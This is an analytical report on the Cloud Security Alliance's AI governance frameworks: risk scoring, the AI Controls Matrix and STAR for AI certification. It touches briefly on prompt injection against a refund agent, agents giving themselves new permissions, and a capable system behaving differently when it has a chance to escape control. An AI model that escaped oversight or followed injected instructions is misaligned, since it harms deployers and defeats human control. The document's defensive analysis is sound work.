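The template fits agents less well. It records who builds, tests and monitors a system, but an agent makes many decisions between those checks. If the retailer's assistant could issue refunds, someone would have to set the largest refund it can give on its own, decide which cases need a person's approval, and be able to stop it at any hour. The template doesn't list these tasks, though the retailer could identify them and add them to its table.

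For the risk of an AI system with too much freedom to act, Rempe refers readers to a separate CSA paper on AI risk management. That paper's advice is to limit the system to approved tasks, build in points where a person checks its work, and keep logs.

The Coalition for Secure AI goes further and grades agents by autonomy. Agents in the lowest grade only provide information, while those in the highest can make decisions across several areas of a business without human oversight. As autonomy rises, responsibility moves from the user towards the application's developer and the company that supplies the agent platform. This makes sense because a person who asks an agent to negotiate with suppliers may see only the signed contract. The firm that deploys the agent still sets its limits and decides when a person must step in.

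An agent can't be the accountable party in a RACI table, so each kind of action needs a person's name next to it. HITRUST, which certifies companies' information security, planned to introduce a requirement in November 2024 that included assigning human accountability for what a company's AI systems do, produce and decide. For refunds, the head of customer service would be accountable even for a payment no employee had approved.

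### How people received the papers

Much of the published praise comes from people involved in the project. The 2024 post quotes all four co-chairs of the working group, one of the lead authors, and the chair of the AI Safety Initiative. Techstrong TV's *AI Organizational Responsibilities with Ken Huang* (2025) is an interview with a lead author of the January paper.

The press mostly repeated what CSA had announced. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance Offers AI Implementation Guidance* mostly lists what the first paper and two others released with it discuss. SecurityInfoWatch's *Cloud Security Alliance releases second paper on ethical implementation of AI* reuses passages from the October press release word for word, and IT Brief New Zealand closely follows the one from January. None of these articles contains an independent judgment of the advice.

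CSA offers a Korean translation of the first paper, which is a weaker sign of interest. So is HITRUST's requirement, which gives a RACI chart as one way to define AI roles. This supports the general approach, but RACI charts are much older than CSA's papers. It is unclear how many companies use CSA's tables, or whether those that do have fewer incidents.

### What surveys show about shadow AI

The evidence that companies have the problem is stronger than the evidence that the papers solve it. Communications of the ACM's *The Real, Significant Threat of Shadow AI* cites a study by the security firm Prompt Security, which found that organizations use 67 AI tools on average and that 90% of the tools lack official approval. Prompt Security sells protection against this risk, and it is unclear how many organizations it studied. The count also gives a tool one employee tried once the same weight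 as a chatbot the whole sales department uses every day.

A 2023 survey by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group has a clearer basis, with more than 1,240 respondents from companies in 87 countries. MIT Sloan reports that 78% of organizations used AI tools from other companies, and more than half used only those. These outside tools accounted for 55% of AI failures, but when so many companies use only outside tools, most failures would come from them even if they were no riskier than tools built in-house. The survey is better evidence that supplier management, a main subject of the January paper, matters to most companies.

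### Leach's 71% figure

Leach spoke at a 2025 conference held by TouchNet, which provides payment systems to universities. According to TouchNet's *6 Themes to take away from COMTEC 2025* (2025), he said that 71% of companies that deployed AI without strong oversight had at least one significant incident within a year. TouchNet credits the figure to "MIT Sloan, 2024" but gives no title, authors or sample size.

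It is unclear whether such a study exists. The survey with Boston Consulting Group doesn't seem to be the source, since it came out a year earlier and its 55% is a share of failures, while Leach's 71% is a share of companies. TouchNet's summary is the only account of the remark, so any mistake could be TouchNet's.

Even if the 71% figure is accurate, it does not show that oversight works. To show that, Leach would also need the share of companies with strong oversight that had an incident. If that share were 30%, the case for oversight would look strong, but if it were 70%, there would be almost no difference. The result also depends on what counts as "significant", since a wrong answer to one customer is far more common than a leaked database. Security managers should ask Leach for the study before showing the figure to their board.

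## The papers on measuring AI risk and checking controls

A company that has filled in a RACI table knows who should test its chatbot, but it still has to work out how much testing the chatbot needs and how an outsider could confirm that the testing happened. To help with this, CSA's other main documents cover how to describe a model's risks, how to score a whole system, which controls to apply, and how a supplier can show customers that it applied them.

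### Describing a model's risks

CSA's AI Model Risk Management Framework, published in July 2024, covers risks that come from the model itself, such as biased data, made-up answers and misuse. The framework has four parts. According to CybersecTools' *Cloud Security Alliance AI Model Risk Management Framework*, model cards describe the model's characteristics, data sheets record where its data came from, risk cards describe its potential risks, and scenario planning covers possible future scenarios.

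According to Cloud Security Alliance Greater China (2025), model cards and data sheets supply the information for assessing risk, risk cards guide the scenario planning, and the scenarios lead to better risk management. For example, the model card for the retailer's support assistant shows that the developers tested it only in English, and the data sheet shows that nearly all the training examples were in English. The retailer therefore writes a risk card about wrong answers in French. In the scenario, the assistant gives hundreds of French-speaking customers the wrong returns deadline during a busy week in January, and nobody on duty reads French well enough to notice. The retailer then adds French tests and records the results on the model card.

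This is a sensible routine for a company that builds models. A company that rents one depends on its supplier for the model card and the data sheet, and if the supplier won't disclose its training data, the data sheet stays mostly blank. The framework also leaves out who should do the work. The Cloud Security Alliance's July 2024 press release refers readers to the core security paper, published that May, for those responsibilities.

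In November 2024, CSA followed with a report on trustworthy AI, in which it urges auditors to look beyond legal compliance, for instance by examining unintended behaviour. Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Report Plots Path to Trustworthy AI* describes an audit method that spans a system's whole life cycle and covers data quality, transparency and reliability.

### Scoring a system

The Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) is meant for comparing one system with another. A council of security chiefs within the AI Safety Initiative developed it, according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2025). CSA previewed it in October 2025 and released it on 12 November. The assessor first asks what could happen in the worst case if the system makes a mistake or someone misuses it, then scores four factors and multiplies them:

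**Risk = criticality × autonomy × permissions × impact**

Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) defines the factors as follows:

- **Criticality** is how much the company depends on the system. A convenience feature scores low, and a system that controls revenue, safety or legal duties scores high.
- **Autonomy** is how far the system can act without a person's approval. A tool that only makes recommendations scores low. One that starts other agents or calls outside services scores high.
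- **Permissions** cover what the system can read, change or pass on. Narrow, read-only access to harmless data is low, and the ability to change live systems is high.
- **Impact** is the most harm that one bad event could plausibly do. Strict limits and easy reversal lower the score.

A score of 1 is low, 2 is medium and 3 is high, so the product runs from 1 to 81. A chatbot that only drafts text for marketers gets 1 for everything, in CSA's own example. For an agent that issues refunds, CSA gives no numbers, so here are three sets that a reasonable assessor might choose:

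| System | Criticality | Autonomy | Permissions | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting chatbot | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Refund agent, lenient assessor | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Refund agent, moderate assessor | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Refund agent, strict assessor | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 54 |

The lenient assessor gives impact a 1 because the retailer caps refunds and can stop them quickly. The strict assessor gives criticality a 3 because CSA advises raising that score for systems that handle payments, permissions a 3 because the agent changes live payment records, and impact a 3 because a trick that works once could work on thousands of orders before anyone notices. CSA's definitions support each choice, yet the highest overall score is almost seven times the lowest. The drafting chatbot's overall score of 1 also depends on it not being able to see anything sensitive. If it could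 read customer records, its permissions score would rise to 2 and its overall score would double.

CSA makes an arithmetic error in its example of a high-risk system, an agent that can change access rules in a live environment. The agent's scores are 3, 2, 3 and 3, which multiply to 54, but CSA gives the total as 48. No four scores from 1 to 3 can multiply to 48. Cloud Security Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025), the October preview, gives the same total. The paper also mentions a "five-point anchor scale" before presenting one with three points, so the 48 may be left over from an earlier draft.

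The result is supposed to determine how strong the controls are. Low-risk systems get basic ones, such as a usage policy, access limits and data protection. Medium-risk systems need most of the AICM, including testing against attacks, detailed logs and a plan for AI incidents. High-risk systems need nearly all of it, with an independent audit at least once a year and a way for people to override the system. CSA imagines a company telling a regulator that it applied 150 controls to a medium-risk system and all 240 or more to a high-risk one.

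CSA doesn't say which scores belong to which tier. It describes a support chatbot that issues refunds by preset rules as medium risk, but the formula doesn't show whether a score of 54 would make it high risk. Companies need to choose their own cut-offs, preferably before they score anything, because they may be tempted to set one just above the score of a project someone wants to launch. Having two people score each system separately and discuss the differences would also help.

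Another problem with multiplying the scores is that one low score pulls down the total. Take an AI system that recommends treatments to doctors, which CSA classes as high risk. It could get 3 for criticality and 3 for impact, but only 2 for permissions, because it just reads patient records, and 1 for autonomy, because a doctor decides. Its total would be 18, a third of the strict assessor's score for the refund agent. CSA advises keeping the four separate scores as well as the total. The separate scores are more useful, because the retailer can see from them that a lower refund limit or a required approval would reduce its risk most cheaply. CSA also wants companies to score a system again when they renew a contract or change the system significantly.

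The formula has little evidence behind it. The paper lists eight sources, including a Medium article, a LinkedIn post and a Wikipedia entry, and reports no test of whether high-scoring systems cause more harm. CBRA is best used to structure a discussion, and small differences in the total score mean very little.

### The AI Controls Matrix

These controls come from the AICM catalogue. Version 1.1, released in June 2026, has 247 controls, up from 243, in 18 domains, according to Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*. It comes with a 320-question questionnaire. The domains include access management, incident response and business continuity, and each control lists which of five parties, from the cloud provider to the AI customer, should handle it.

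Most of the AICM is ordinary cloud security. It includes everything in CSA's older Cloud Controls Matrix, which has 207 controls according to Timewell's *CSA STAR Level 2 Third-Party Audit Guide*. That leaves about 40 for AI. The only entirely new domain is Model Security, with 13 controls against threats such as tampering with a model or stealing its weights. The large share of cloud controls makes sense, since an attacker who steals an administrator's password doesn't need to trick the model. A company with a good cloud security programme has therefore already done much of the work.

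One control, AIS-11, applies directly to the refund agent. Its full text is "Establish security boundaries for agents." The Cloud Security Alliance's guidance for AI customers adds eight steps. Companies should set limits for each agent based on its role and the sensitivity of the data, check its inputs and outputs, isolate it while it runs, and keep the same rules in testing as in live use. They should also document the limits, review them regularly, try to break through them, and plant decoys where appropriate. For the refund agent, the limits might allow it to open only the order in question and send refunds only to the original card. A decoy could be a fake customer account that no real request would involve, so any attempt to open it would set off an alarm.

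An auditor checks something rather different. For a company that buys a finished agent, Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* lists five points under AIS-11:

1. The acceptable use policy covers agents, and staff know about it.
2. Employees receive training before they use agents.
3. The company approves each tool on the basis of a written risk assessment.
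4. It monitors how staff use agents.
5. It requires suppliers to document what their agents can do and how they control them.

None of these points involves trying to get an improper refund out of the agent. A retailer could meet all five without knowing whether its refund limit works, even though the implementation guidance recommends testing it. A buyer who relies on the audit should also ask for the test results.

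AIS-15, the control on prompt injection, requires a way for the model to distinguish a user's instructions from data and from the operator's instructions. The guidance suggests marking each kind of text with border strings or tags. An attacker can imitate these marks, as CSA had already pointed out in its 2023 ChatGPT paper. They still help against careless attacks, but the limits under AIS-11 matter more.

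### How the AICM overlaps with other standards

Bregkou reports how many of the 247 controls have an equivalent in five other frameworks:

| Framework | What it is | Full equivalent | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSI AIC4 | German government criteria for AI cloud services | 210 | 34 | 3 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | International standard for managing AI in an organization | 145 | 97 | 5 |
| AIUC-1 | Certification standard for AI agents | 70 | 73 | 104 |
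| EU AI Act | European Union law on AI | 50 | 112 | 85 |
| NIST AI RMF and AI 600-1 | US guidance on AI risk | 18 | 119 | 110 |

Only five AICM controls have no counterpart in ISO 42001. Bregkou explains that ISO 42001 sets requirements for management and the AICM gives the practical steps. For example, a management standard might require a company to control its AI risks, and AIS-11 then leads it to set limits for a particular agent. The gap with NIST is much bigger because, according to Bregkou, NIST leaves data centre security and similar matters to its other publications.

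A company certified under ISO 42001 can use these counts to estimate how much of the AICM it already covers, but a company that follows the AICM can't use the table to find out which ISO requirements it still has to meet. Nor can it use the table to find out which EU AI Act requirements it still has to meet. Missing one of those could bring a fine, so the company's lawyers should start from the Act's own list of duties.

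### What each level of STAR for AI proves

STAR for AI lets a supplier publish evidence that it follows the AICM. Suppose the company selling the refund agent says nobody can make the agent exceed a retailer's refund limit.

At Level 1, the supplier answers the AICM questionnaire itself and posts the answers in CSA's registry. The posted answers prove only that the supplier made the claims, but they have some value because it is easier to hold a company to a public statement than to a salesperson's remark.

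The supplier can also submit its answers to Valid-AI-ted, CSA's AI-based scoring service. A passing score earns a badge for completeness, clarity and "governance maturity", according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2025). The software assesses the written answers and doesn't test the agent. The cloud version costs $595, or nothing for corporate members, and allows ten attempts within a year with detailed feedback. If the AI version works the same way, a supplier could pass by improving the wording of its answers.

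Level 2 uses an outside auditor, who can ask for logs and settings and interview the engineers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* now lists routes through ISO 42001, ISO 27001 (the general standard for managing information security), and SOC 2, an audit report that many software companies already have. The Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* lists a fourth route that combines the two ISO standards. All four also require a questionnaire that has gone through Valid-AI-ted.

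Level 2 gave less assurance when it started in November 2025. Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025) lists its three components as an ISO 42001 certificate, the questionnaire and a software score. The outside auditor therefore examined how the company managed AI, but didn't have to check its answers about the AICM. Companies could also answer "yes" for a control with minor gaps if they documented the gaps and set a date for fixing them. Cloud Security Alliance's *Requirements for Bodies Providing STAR for AI Certification* (2026), published in March, sets rules for auditors who assess the AICM's controls as part of an ISO audit. Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditors Guidance Document STAR for AI Certification* (2026) gives them a scale for scoring how well a company manages each area.

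Leach's 2023 advice to let STAR "be a guide" is therefore easier to follow for AI now than it was then. A buyer should check a listing's level, route and date, and whether it covers the product on offer. Even a recent Level 2 listing doesn't prove that the refund agent can't be tricked, because the supplier may have changed the model since the audit.

### The catastrophic risk annex

In April 2026, CSA announced an addition to the AICM and STAR for AI that covers much larger dangers, including people losing control of an AI system and irreversible harm to society. According to CSA's *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane*, Coefficient Giving supports the project, which runs in four phases from June 2026 to December 2027 and ends with a report on the state of controls for these dangers.

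CSA wants the annex to focus on what companies can test in systems already in use. For example, an auditor can check whether a shutdown switch works or whether an agent can give itself new permissions. It is much harder to test whether a very capable system would behave differently if it had a real chance to escape control, so passing the annex's tests would be weak evidence against the worst cases.

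### Reception, cost and complexity

In March 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that the AICM had won a CSO Award, which the trade publication CSO gives to security projects. CyberMaterial's *2026 CSO Award Winners Showcase Cyber* reports that 64 organizations were honoured that year. The award suggests that people in the trade respect the AICM, but it is not a test of the controls.

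Microsoft and Zendesk, which makes customer service software, were the first companies to reach Level 2, on the day it opened in November 2025. In CSA's announcement, Oliver Bell of Microsoft praised the programme's "verifiable, standards-based assurance", and Vinay Patel of Zendesk called it "independently validated". Both companies were advertising their own certificates, and Microsoft had been a partner of the AI Safety Initiative since 2023. Their certificates also date from the period when software scored the AICM answers. According to BriefGlance's *Andesite AI Secures Cloud Security Alliance AI-STAR Level 2 Certification*, Andesite qualified ten weeks later and was only the third company to do so.

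The praise in the press release for the Model Risk Management Framework also came from insiders. The release quotes Vani Mittal, a lead author, and Caleb Sima, who chaired the initiative. Outside CSA, *Entering the AI Controls Matrix*, in the newsletter Resilient Cyber, welcomed the AICM as free and independent of any vendor. *CSA AI Controls Matrix*, on the blog of the security vendor Tripwire, was also favourable, but it mistakenly counted supply chain management, which CSA carried over from its cloud matrix, among the domains specific to AI. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) considered the audit and assessment materials more important than the four extra controls, which seems right. It also listed the Model Security domain as new in version 1.1, but that domain had been in the matrix from the start.

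The materials are very long. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) runs to about 750,000 characters, the length of a long novel, and covers only one of the five roles. Some of that length is repetition, because the guidance shared by all providers often appears twice under the same control.

Cost is harder to estimate. Timewell estimates that a Level 2 audit under the cloud version of STAR costs €40,000 to €120,000, and says that companies with an existing ISO 27001 certificate or SOC 2 report often pay only 20% to 40% extra. An AI audit could cost more or less. Even the low end would be out of proportion for the twelve-person shop, but the shop can read its suppliers' listings for free.

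Choosing between the standards is confusing even for specialists. Colby (2026), in *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001*, finds ISO 42001 stronger on leadership and governance and the AICM more detailed on technical controls. Colby works for an audit firm that sells such assessments. She also writes that Level 2 requires an ISO 42001 certificate, which was true in November 2025 but contradicts the routes CSA now lists. CSA comes closest to addressing the complexity in *Zero-to-Hero* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), a short decision guide from August that is meant to help a company find its route in minutes. Its summary refers to "the eight AICM control domains", but the AICM has 18.

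It is unclear whether companies that adopt the AICM or join STAR for AI have fewer incidents. A simple comparison with other companies wouldn't answer this, because the first companies to seek a new certificate are usually the ones that already take security seriously. Andesite, for instance, also holds a SOC 2 report, three ISO certificates and one from HITRUST, so a lack of incidents there would be weak evidence that STAR for AI reduces them.
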